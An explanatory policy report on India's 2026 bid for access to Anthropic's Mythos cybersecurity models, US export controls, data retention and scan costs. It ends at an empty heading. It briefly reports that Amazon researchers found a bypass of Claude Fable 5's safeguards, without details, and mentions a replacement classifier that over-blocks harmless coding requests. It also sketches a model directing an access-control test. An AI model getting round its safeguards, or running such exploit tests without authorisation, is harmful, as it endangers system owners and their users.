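In late May, Bloomberg reported that India was testing some of its most sensitive public-facing software to learn how vulnerable it was to Mythos. The full account appears in The Star's *Indian government, tech firms running tests for Mythos threat* (2026). The unnamed officials behind it described three pieces of work:

- Infosys was testing its software and wanted to develop patches for Finacle, a platform that banks in many countries use.
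- Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), which runs India's passport system, was testing its own software.
- CERT-In was testing Aadhaar and the systems that people use to log in to government services.

The tests had begun without Mythos, which Infosys and TCS did not have. The two companies were using the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch vulnerabilities. The officials did not say which tools CERT-In was using, how many flaws anyone had found or whether the Finacle patches existed yet. Infosys, TCS and MeitY did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

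India was still only planning to use Mythos. It wanted the model in a secure setup, preferably within the country. It had identified a facility where it could test the model with sensitive data and shortlisted sectors and experts for the work.

Other outlets blurred this distinction. Business Today, retelling the Bloomberg story, wrote that India's government and technology companies were working together to test the model and that Infosys and TCS would probably get access to it, though it added that many companies were using Claude Opus 4.7 instead. By 3 June, Business Today (2026) was citing Bloomberg as reporting that Infosys, TCS and CERT-In would be given access, although the original Bloomberg story described no such decision.

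Anthropic had told Indian authorities that the US government would decide whether and when to share Mythos with any country or company. The Star's account mentions no law giving the US government this power, so Anthropic may have been deferring voluntarily. Either way, India could not secure access by dealing with Anthropic alone, and its foreign ministry was now leading the talks with US officials.

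The US ambassador, Sergio Gor, told Bloomberg that India had asked for "access to various things" and that Washington was looking at the requests because India was a trusted partner, but he promised nothing. Another Indian official said that closer cooperation with the US would help protect sensitive networks and reduce reliance on rivals such as China.

### The expansion of 2 June

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was extending Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. The expansion followed several weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. It brought the total to about 200 organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic did not name the new organisations or their countries.

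Anthropic said it had chosen partners because a successful attack on any one's code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, though it did not present that figure as a minimum for joining. The expansion brought in more organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many were vendors, companies or non-profits that maintain software on which many others rely.

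The Financial Times obtained a list of 14 countries from a person familiar with the matter: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. Adding the US and the UK would make 16, which is consistent with Anthropic's "more than 15".

Outlook Business' *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and What Does India's Access Mean?* called India's inclusion notable because the country belongs to neither NATO nor the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Japan, South Korea and Switzerland are also outside both groups, but Japan and South Korea have defence treaties with the US. India and Switzerland were therefore the only countries on the list without any of these ties to the US. India had evidently made a persuasive case for its inclusion, though neither Anthropic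 nor Washington publicly explained the choice.

The Financial Times also named some recipients, including the South Korean companies Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom, the payments network Swift, NATO, and the European Union's cyber security agency, ENISA. None of those it named was Indian.

### Which Indian organisations were chosen

The Economic Times reported on 3 June, according to MyInd, that unnamed officials had confirmed early access for Indian organisations in cyber security, telecoms, banking and finance. The officials would not name the organisations. One said that Anthropic had asked the new participants to keep quiet for a couple of days and would announce the names itself.

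Three days later, *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the news agency PTI published on Rediff, still did not include the names. Anthropic did not immediately answer PTI's email. The Indian Express published a more specific report, which Vajiram & Ravi summarises. SuperKalam's *Key cybersecurity agencies set to get access to Anthropic's Mythos* apparently covers the same article.

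| Account | Indian recipients | Wording on access |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, 2 June | None named | India among the countries "to be granted access" |
| MyInd, 4 June, from the Economic Times | Fewer than ten, in cyber security, telecoms, banking and finance; possibly CERT-In | "have received early access" |
| Rediff, 6 June, from PTI | Fewer than ten, both government agencies and private firms | "have secured access" |
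| SuperKalam | CERT-In, NCIIPC, I4C and DIP | "set to get access" |
| Vajiram & Ravi, from the Indian Express | The same four, plus some research institutions | The four had received access or were "in line to receive" it |

DIP is the Department of Telecommunications' Digital Intelligence Platform. The four bodies report to four different authorities, so if the list was right, MeitY would have controlled only one of the accounts.

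The accounts are only just compatible, because with fewer than ten places in all, the four government bodies would leave at most five for the research institutions, banks and telecom companies. CERT-In is the most credible name because it appears in three of the accounts and the government had specifically requested access for it, but the official quoted by the Economic Times said only that the recipients "could" include it.

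NCIIPC had also asked for access. It and CERT-In planned to search for vulnerabilities in India's banking and power systems. The inclusion of I4C, which deals with online fraud, is harder to explain.

CERT-In and NCIIPC do not maintain most of the code they help protect, so they do not closely match Anthropic's description of its new partners. ENISA is in a similar position, which suggests that Anthropic made room for public agencies that could help many operators at once. India's large software companies fit the description better, because Anthropic said many of its new partners maintained widely used products, and Finacle is one such product. However, the Economic Times reported that these companies were not on the list. Talks about including their security and AI teams were continuing, according to Vajiram & Ravi.

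### Chosen but not yet connected

Each of the 150 organisations had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. In its announcement, Anthropic did not list those requirements or say how long the checks would take. Business Today noted on 3 June that the new organisations would not get access automatically, but other outlets ran headlines saying that Indian firms had gained it.

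After passing the checks, an agency such as CERT-In would still have needed a sandbox, staff to triage the findings and permission from the owners of the systems it wanted to scan. The facility that India had identified in May may have shortened this work, but the officials had not said that it was ready.

The US order of 12 June cut off India's access ten days after the expansion. Chowdhury (2026), in *Mythos Blocked*, an Economic Times podcast, said that India had "only just gained access" when this happened. Some Indian organisations may have used the model in those ten days, but no account describes a scan by any of them. CERT-In probably did not use it then, because Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* reported its access as news only in the autumn.

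## The US order that cut off foreign users, June 2026

In May, Anthropic told Indian authorities that the US government would decide who received Mythos, though nobody had cited a law giving it this power. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department claimed the power under export-control law and barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models. It withdrew the order 18 days later, but Glasswing members outside the US still had to wait for Claude Mythos 5. By July, no US order prevented India from using the model it was negotiating for.

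### The new models of 9 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and offered Claude Mythos 5 to everyone who already had Claude Mythos Preview. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5 as comparable to Claude Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases. A scan that cost $375 with the older model would cost $150 with the new one.

Claude Fable 5 couldn't do the same job for an agency such as CERT-In, because separate AI systems called classifiers detected requests about cyber security and passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

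One of Anthropic's conditions was that it would keep all traffic on both models for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. If CERT-In scanned the code behind a government login system, Anthropic would hold that code, and any flaws the model found in it, for a month. Anthropic promised to log every time an employee looked at such data and not to train models on it. The condition was still awkward for India, which had been pressing since May for Claude to run on Indian servers.

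Anthropic also planned to add users of Claude Mythos 5 "in consultation with the US government", so the government already had some influence over who joined before the Commerce Department intervened.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. Its main demand was that Anthropic obtain a licence before supplying either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign national, wherever that person was. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes this demand. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance and gave no reason for the restriction.

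The order covered Indian engineers in Anthropic's offices as well as officials in Delhi. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), so Infosys and TCS could keep testing their software with Claude Opus 4.7.

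The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier AI model. The firm's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) also warned companies that foreign employees and contractors might reach a restricted model indirectly, through tools that send it requests automatically. That was a particular risk for India's software industry, because its engineers often work inside the systems of American clients. If Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality, an American bank might have kept access to the model while its Indian contractors lost it.

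### How using a model can count as an export

Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a certain export. BIS does not have to publish a draft rule or invite comments first, so the requirement applies immediately. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

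Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the department to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- The Export Administration Regulations allow BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

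India is not one of those countries. Commerce could argue that somebody in a friendly country might pass the access on to China. But the law firm Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these grounds to demand a licence for every foreign person.

Commerce also had to show that Anthropic exported something when a foreigner used its model. An analyst at CERT-In who used Claude Mythos 5 would send code to a server in the US, which would run the model and send text back. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, would stay on the server. Tech Policy Press described this as access to a capability crossing the border without the technology itself.

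US law defines exports broadly. If an engineer in California gives controlled source code to an Indian colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a "deemed export". But the rule applies only if the engineer "releases" the technology, which means revealing it. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Anthropic releases nothing to ordinary users, because they never see the model's weights, design or source code.

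BIS's record supports that argument. In a 2016 rule, it explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, and in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had treated the use of software on a remote server as outside export controls. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

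Commerce had two plausible replies. The first is that anyone with access can extract the technology through distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. But the regulations don't treat handing over a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Both methods are slow and copy only part of the technology, so it is hard to see why only distillation should count.

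The second reply is that the model's answers are exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thought this could arguably cover answers that help with cyberattacks. The argument is much stronger for Claude Mythos 5, which writes exploits for approved users, than for Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers are meant to stop it from writing them. Even if the argument holds, Lutnick had restricted whole models, not particular answers. To defend such a broad ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

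Rozenshtein thought the legal framework plausible on its face, but he too doubted that remote use of a model was an export. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer that had used Claude Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the order. Commerce withdrew the order a week later but did not give up its reading of the law. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a congressional committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

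### The government's concern and Anthropic's objections

The Commerce Department acted after researchers at Amazon reported a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

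US officials were especially worried about Chinese and Russian military intelligence, according to *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reports that they also accused Anthropic of allowing China access to Mythos, but gives no evidence for the charge. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, later defended the order as protection for the critical infrastructure of the US and its allies, as Seth reported in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026). But the order also took Mythos away from Glasswing's foreign members, who had joined the programme to use it to protect such infrastructure.

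Anthropic complied but objected. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, that the flaws in question were minor, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It argued that no company could release a new model if the government recalled one whenever somebody found a narrow gap in its safeguards. Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process that Congress had set in law.

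These claims came from a company that had just lost its newest product, and Amazon's report is not public, but the claims have some support. A security researcher who said she had read the report also thought the order disproportionate, according to heise online. Kessler told the committee that BIS had relied on the government's evaluation of the risks, and that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Researchers at the center had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

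The concern about Claude Fable 5 also does not explain why the order covered Claude Mythos 5. Approved organisations already had Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards, so a gap in Claude Fable 5's safeguards made no difference to them. Fear of foreign intelligence services might justify restricting Claude Mythos 5, but Lutnick did not argue this in his letter. India's agencies appear to have lost their chance to use Claude Mythos 5 because of a dispute about Claude Fable 5.

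Some people suspected that the order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the Department of Defense had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic was still fighting that decision in court when the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, welcomed the June order. The administration reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities.

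But on 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request. Hostility to Anthropic may have made the administration more willing to issue a formal order, but its concern clearly extended to other companies. India therefore could not expect to avoid the US government's influence by switching to another leading American supplier.

On 18 June four members of Congress (2026) asked Lutnick what evidence he had for the order, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls removed, with answers due by 26 June. At Kessler's hearing in July, the senior Democrat on the committee, Gregory Meeks, complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies. Foreign governments also had no published standard to meet.

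### How Commerce reversed the order

Lutnick first relaxed the order on 26 June. He allowed Anthropic to supply Claude Mythos 5, without a licence, to the organisations on a list attached to his letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 US organisations, among them large companies and federal agencies, and their foreign employees could use the model too. An Indian citizen working for a company on the list could therefore use Claude Mythos 5, but CERT-In could not. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

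On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to three terms:

- to look for security risks proactively and deal with them;
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

Commerce could bring back the restrictions if Anthropic broke these terms or if circumstances changed.

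Anthropic also committed to giving government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, telling officials quickly about serious ways to bypass those safeguards, and providing staff and computing power for joint research. It had also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases but blocked harmless coding requests more often.

These promises built on an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June, the day of the Glasswing expansion. The order called for a voluntary scheme in which developers could show a new model to the government up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Under such a scheme, US officials would help decide whether an Indian agency was among the first users of a future model.

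| Date | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Existing Mythos users can upgrade | On public sale |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | More than 100 US organisations cleared | Still off |
| 30 June | Controls withdrawn, but international partners still waiting | Controls withdrawn |
| 1 July | No date for international partners | Back on sale worldwide |

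On 30 June, Anthropic said it had restored Claude Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government about its other American partners and the international ones. Bove wrote the next day that both models were available again to their respective users, which overstated access to Mythos 5.

Yet Lutnick had said publicly that exports of either model no longer required a licence, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Anthropic was apparently legally free to give CERT-In an account on 1 July. It held back because it had agreed to cooperate with a US government that could reimpose the controls with another letter. In some ways this was harder for India to deal with than a licence requirement, because a licence application has a procedure and ends in a decision, whereas India now needed Anthropic and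 the US government to reach an informal understanding about Indian access.

Europe also had a long wait. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was reportedly chosen at the same time as India's organisations but obtained Claude Mythos 5 only in September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that ENISA was testing the model by 10 September, ten weeks after Lutnick withdrew the controls.

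### Whether Claude Mythos Preview stayed open

The older Claude Mythos Preview could have served as a substitute, since it was nearly as capable. Anthropic said the order did not apply to it because Lutnick had restricted only the two new models. According to heise online, several companies told Bloomberg in June that they could still use it. Only Cisco and the security company Dragos, both American, confirmed this officially.

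But ENISA lost its access after the order, according to the same report. Anthropic declined to comment, so it is unclear whether the company had withdrawn the older model from foreign members as a precaution or whether ENISA had been due to receive only the new one.

No Indian organisation is known to have kept access to Claude Mythos Preview. The Indian members had joined at the same time as ENISA and had to pass the same security checks, so ENISA is a better guide to their position than Cisco, which had been a launch partner since April. The Indian members were probably left with no Mythos model.

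### India's debate about building its own models

The shutdown strengthened Indian calls for "sovereign" AI, meaning models that India builds or at least controls. India was Anthropic's second-largest market, so the US order suddenly took a product away from many people there. Two days later, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) described proposals for a fund of 500 billion rupees a year, or about $5 billion. Others wanted India to adopt open-source models, including Chinese ones. In an opinion article, *The Anthropic Suspension*, Major General Dilawar Singh (2026) argued for less dependence on foreign AI and heavy investment in Indian models.

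The case for an Indian model is that no foreign official could switch it off if India owned the weights and ran them on its own servers. CERT-In could also scan Aadhaar's code without sending it to the US or leaving a copy with Anthropic for 30 days.

One objection to the proposed fund is its cost, about 64 times India's cyber security budget for 2025–26. The money might still not produce a model as good as Claude Mythos 5, and part of it could instead pay for people to triage flaws and write patches, who were already in short supply everywhere.

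Time is a more serious problem, because Anthropic expected other developers to match Mythos within a year. An Indian project that began in June 2026 would have to hire researchers, obtain computing power and train several generations of models before it caught up. It could protect India against a later cut-off, but it would do little about the vulnerabilities that attackers might find in 2026.

An Indian model would not end the country's dependence on the US government either. Developers train leading models on large numbers of advanced chips, most of them designed by American companies, and BIS has already used "is informed" letters to block chip sales to China. India has much better relations with the US than China does, but the June order alarmed Indians because it applied to friendly countries too.

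Open models are a quicker and cheaper alternative. Anyone can download such a model's weights and run it offline, and its developer can't take that copy back. Anthropic's defence against the order included some evidence in favour of open models. The company found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws as Claude Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. Moonshot has published earlier Kimi models for anyone to download.

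However, Anthropic was trying to show that those flaws were easy to find, so the result does not show that Kimi K2.7 matches Claude Mythos 5. AISLE's tests had also shown that cheap models can raise many false alarms. Using Chinese models would also be politically difficult, since India hoped to rely less on China. Running a Chinese model on an offline computer would stop it from sending Indian code abroad, but CERT-In would find it hard to prove that nobody had trained the model to overlook certain flaws.

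India could run open models on its less sensitive systems immediately, fund its own research for the longer term, and at the same time keep asking for Mythos to examine its most important code. The 500 billion rupees would have been a poor substitute for that request in 2026, because no sum could have bought a comparable Indian model in time.

### The assurance at the Pax Silica summit

Krishnan raised the shutdown with US officials in Washington in late June, when he led India's delegation to the second Pax Silica summit. Pax Silica is a US-led initiative to build AI supply chains that do not depend on China. By July, 22 other countries and the European Union had signed on.

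On 25 June Krishnan told the South China Morning Post that the Americans had mentioned that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off". He added, "I think that was an assurance" (Seth, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, 2026). He understood that the US was mainly concerned about how people might use the models and was considering a way to review them before release.

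He put it differently to the Indian news agency ANI, saying India had told the Americans that it could not have "abrupt cutoffs" in a technology it was supposed to rely on. He said the Americans had then explained how they would ensure that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue", according to Times of Oman's *US pursuing measured approach on Anthropic AI models, in talks with India* (2026).

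The first version protects a country that already has a model, but India did not have Claude Mythos 5 at the time. The second might help India obtain it, but only if Washington counted India as a trusted partner, a phrase the US ambassador had used for India in May. But the following day, Lutnick's first list of approved organisations contained only American ones.

Helberg, giving the American side to ANI, called the talks "very sensitive national security discussions" and described a "gradual, measured approach" to releasing the models, including for use in critical infrastructure such as power grids. He did not repeat the assurance, which is consistent with a government that wanted to avoid committing itself. He defended the restrictions in an interview with the South China Morning Post three weeks later.

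Indian headlines sounded much more certain than Krishnan, who had said "I think". OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026), a collection of press reports, includes a Financial Express headline about a "massive AI guarantee" and an NDTV Profit headline saying that India had secured a "Tech Access Guarantee". None of the American statements supports the word "guarantee". Krishnan is a senior official who was in the room, so US officials probably said something reassuring, but he described an understanding, not a signed commitment.

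Lutnick's letters are better evidence of what Washington had committed to. On 26 June, a day after Krishnan spoke, Lutnick reserved the right to remove any organisation from his list at any time. On 30 June he reserved the right to restore the controls altogether, with no exception for India or trusted partners.

Krishnan did not say who gave the assurance. If it came from Helberg's State Department, it may not have restrained Commerce. Kessler told Congress in July that BIS could issue an "is informed" letter without the State Department's formal approval, and that other agencies had not reviewed the June order.

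## India's request to Washington, July 2026

Krishnan came back from the Pax Silica summit with a verbal assurance but no access to Claude Mythos 5. On 3 July he spoke at the Cybersecurity 360 Summit, which the Confederation of Indian Industry (CII) organised with MeitY and CERT-In. According to IANS, he said India was talking to its American counterparts about Project Glasswing because it wanted to "stress-test our systems on Anthropic's systems".

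Gupta (2026), in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, quotes Krishnan as calling India "one of the trusted countries to explore participation in Anthropic's Glasswing exercise" and reports him saying that it could not wait for that process. The government was already testing critical code with other models, which he estimated were 60 to 70 per cent as capable as Mythos. Exploring participation is much less than the "secured access" that PTI had reported in June, and is probably the more accurate description.

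The request seems to have been a brief part of a speech about other things. CII's *Cybersecurity Requires Constant Vigilance and Security-by-Design* (2026), the organiser's summary, does not mention Glasswing. It covers Krishnan's advice that at least 15 per cent of government IT spending should go to cyber security and that companies should report every incident to CERT-In.

On 13 July, Krishnan said the government had approached both US officials and the companies that develop frontier models, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). He said India wanted access to other frontier models as well as Mythos, and that access required a "formal process", which the two sides were still negotiating. He acknowledged that US export restrictions remained a hurdle, and he called CERT-In's work with other models a "dry run" for Mythos's arrival.

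He probably made these remarks at the launch of the *Digital Threat Report 2025-26*. Deccan Chronicle's *India Must Build Resilient Software And Hardware Systems To Withstand Cyber Threats* covers his speech there that day. He also discussed a recent cyber incident at Tata Electronics, one of Apple's main manufacturers in India, and said nothing critical had been lost, according to Prokerala's *Govt finds no evidence of critical data loss* (2026).

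Krishnan did not say whose formal process it was. It could have been Anthropic's security checks, an agreement between the two governments, or a contract covering both. It was probably not an application for an export licence, because Anthropic had not needed one since 30 June.

### Why India was still asking

Indian newspapers reported in early June that Indian organisations were getting the model, but those organisations still had to pass Anthropic's security checks, and the US order cut off Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June. The government was therefore still asking for the model in July.

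India's participants still did not get the model when the controls ended on 30 June. Gupta reported a few days later that only the programme's original participants had Claude Mythos 5. India therefore had places in the programme, but no one has shown that its participants could use the model.

The July talks were presumably about turning those places into working accounts, though no official has said so. Krishnan may have wanted more than the June places, since he mentioned other frontier models, and in May the government had also wanted Anthropic's models to run on Indian servers.

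### Why Krishnan still cited export restrictions

Krishnan's remark about export restrictions is harder to explain, because Lutnick had withdrawn the controls on both models two weeks earlier. Gupta also wrote that the US had lifted its restrictions on Claude Fable 5 but kept those on Claude Mythos 5. That was legally wrong but close to India's situation in practice, because Anthropic was still withholding Mythos 5 from foreign members until Washington agreed. This would have seemed like an export restriction to officials in Delhi.

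The news of 1 July was also confusing. Anthropic added a one-line update to its announcement saying that access to both models was restored, and someone who read only that line would have thought Glasswing's foreign members had the model back.

Krishnan may have meant something broader than the informal hold on Claude Mythos 5. IANS paraphrased him as referring to restrictions on "advanced AI technologies", which could include the US controls on AI chips. The hold is still the most likely meaning, because he was explaining why India did not have the model.

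### Whose consent India needed

An Indian agency could not scan anything until Anthropic, the US government and the owner of the system had all agreed.

| What India needed | Who decided | Position in mid-July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A place in Glasswing | Anthropic, after consulting US officials | Reported in June for fewer than ten organisations |
| A pass in the security checks | Anthropic | No public result |
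| Agreement to supply Claude Mythos 5 to foreign members | Anthropic and the US government | Still under discussion on 30 June |
| A sandbox and trained staff | CERT-In | Sandbox in use with other models |
| Permission to test a system | Its owner, such as NPCI or UIDAI | Not known |

In the spring, the US government had stopped Anthropic from adding organisations to Glasswing, according to *The Making of a Mythos*. Meghna Pradhan wrote the analysis in May for the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses, a think tank in New Delhi.

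*US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist, 2026) noted that US officials had not explained how they chose the American organisations that regained access to Claude Mythos 5 on 26 June. India therefore did not know what it had to prove to get access too.

The main delay appears to have been over the agreement to supply foreign members. It held up all of Glasswing's international partners, including ENISA, which waited until September, so CERT-In's own preparations were probably not the main cause.

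This is still an inference. Anthropic has not published its security requirements, so both agencies may have taken a long time to meet them. India may also have prolonged the talks by asking for local hosting. CERT-In was still practising in July, which suggests it had some work left to do, although nothing in Krishnan's remarks indicates that the Americans were waiting for it.

### How Indian code would reach the model

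Claude Mythos 5 runs in data centres belonging to Anthropic or a cloud company, so CERT-In would have to send the model everything it wanted examined. To check a water company's billing website, for example, the agency could put a copy of the site, filled with invented customers, in a sandbox on its own computers in Delhi. A program there would send the model its instructions and a list of the site's files.

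The model might reply with a request for the file that fetches bills. After reading it, the model might send the program an instruction to log in as the owner of account 1001 and request the bill for account 1002. The sandbox would run that test and return an invented neighbour's bill. The model would then write a report describing the flaw and how to reproduce it.

The source code would leave India this way, one file at a time, along with the test results, but no real customer's data would. The report is the most sensitive part because it would show an attacker exactly where to look. The model would write it in the data centre before CERT-In received it.

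### Who would hold the data and who could read it

Anthropic keeps Mythos traffic for at least 30 days, and may keep it longer if it is investigating misuse or the law requires it. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the data stays in Amazon's or Google's systems if the customer uses the model through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. If the customer uses Anthropic's own platform, Anthropic holds the data. None of these options comes with a promise that the data will stay in India.

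Anthropic later offered some customers more control over their data. Its *Covered Models* describes a temporary option to have no data kept, and a scheme, starting in autumn 2026, that lets organisations store the monitoring data in cloud systems they control. These options would address much of India's concern, but the offer names only the Fable models, whose safeguards restrict the security work that CERT-In wanted to do.

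By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored data. Automated systems check it for signs of misuse, and a small group of approved reviewers can open what those systems flag. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Eligible customers can also manage their own encryption keys. However, a vulnerability scan contains much of what the automated systems are designed to flag, so reviewers might open CERT-In's traffic more often than an ordinary company's, unless Anthropic adjusts the systems for approved security teams.

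If India got terms similar to those of Anthropic's Glasswing partners, CERT-In could decide for itself whom to tell about a flaw. It could, for example, report a flaw in a bank's software directly to the bank. In May, Anthropic told its partners they could share findings, tools and code at their own discretion, including with companies outside Glasswing, according to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). Anthropic said it had never had a special non-disclosure agreement for Glasswing, but its contracts contained confidentiality protections that partners had asked for.

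The US government's position is less clear. On 30 June Anthropic promised to take part in a US clearinghouse through which government agencies deal with vulnerabilities. It did not say it would hand over flaws its customers had found, and doing so could breach the confidentiality terms. Still, India had good reason to want a written promise that Anthropic would not hand over flaws in Indian systems.

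### What a scan would cost

Suppose, for illustration, that CERT-In checks a program of one million lines. At roughly ten tokens a line, the model would read 10 million tokens on each pass. Over 100 passes, looking for different flaws, it would read 1 billion tokens. Suppose it also wrote 100 million tokens of reasoning, tests and reports.

| Model | Price per million tokens, read / written | Reading | Writing | Total |
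|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos Preview | $25 / $125 | $25,000 | $12,500 | $37,500 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | $10 / $50 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |

Anthropic confirmed the lower prices when it launched Claude Mythos 5. By November, prices had fallen further for the public series. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 and $40, which would reduce the total to $12,000. It also lists a charge of $0.20 per million tokens for text stored from an earlier request, so reading the same program repeatedly could cost much less than the example suggests.

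Checking the results would probably cost more than the scan. Even at $10 an hour, spending 5,000 hours checking 1,000 findings would cost $50,000, not including the cost of writing patches.

### The case for using Mythos

Krishnan mainly argued that India could find and fix old weaknesses before anyone exploited them. He said on 13 July that Mythos had uncovered flaws in widely used software that people had missed, considered unimportant or found too expensive to fix.

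A scan can help find flaws that people have missed. It can also show that a seemingly minor flaw is dangerous, as when Claude Mythos Preview combined several flaws in Linux to take over a machine. It does much less to speed up repairs. MP-IDSA's analysis explains that Indian banks have built layers of their own software around old central systems that are hard to change, so a flaw in those systems can take a long time to fix.

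Pradhan also said the matter was urgent because the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 had won the 2026 Tianfu Cup, a hacking competition, with an AI agent that reportedly found about 1,000 vulnerabilities. Investigators have often traced attacks on Indian infrastructure to China. If attackers can already search Indian software with tools like this, refusing to use Mythos will not keep the flaws secret and will leave India knowing less about them than the attackers do.

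This is a good argument for searching Indian code with AI, but not necessarily with Mythos. CyberPeace's *Building India's Cyber Shield* describes how CERT-In went ahead with open-source and other models despite the lack of one frontier model. Mythos would help further if it found flaws those models miss and reduced the time people spend checking false alarms.

### Sending code and weaknesses abroad

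Pradhan thought it might be counterintuitive for India to have a completely foreign AI system audit organisations such as NPCI when the government was pushing to keep data in the country. A payment system's code shows how the system checks identities and moves money, and that information would help an attacker even if the model found no flaws.

One reply is that India's critical systems already depend on foreign software, as Pradhan pointed out. American companies wrote some of it, and anyone can read the open-source parts. If CERT-In scanned an open-source login program that an Indian bank uses, it would reveal little beyond which version the bank runs. This reply does not apply to code that UIDAI or NPCI wrote, so CERT-In would do better to start with shared software and wait for better terms before scanning Aadhaar's and UPI's own code.

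A list of unpatched flaws would be more dangerous in the wrong hands than the code itself. Reports that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos against foreign networks gave India a reason to worry about American intelligence as well as criminals. Anthropic's logs and its small group of reviewers reduce the risk that an employee misuses the data, but they would not protect it from a US court or agency with the legal power to demand it.

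A flaw is mostly harmless once every affected organisation has installed the patch. If CERT-In could get that done within 30 days, the flaws in the data Anthropic held would soon be fixed. India's record suggests this would be difficult. The WannaCry attack of 2017 hit Indian systems two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used, because their operators had not installed the patch or were running outdated software. Pradhan warned that a model like Mythos might find more serious flaws than India's understaffed agencies could handle. A small scan would therefore be safer and easier to manage than a large one.

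### Depending on a service that can be cut off

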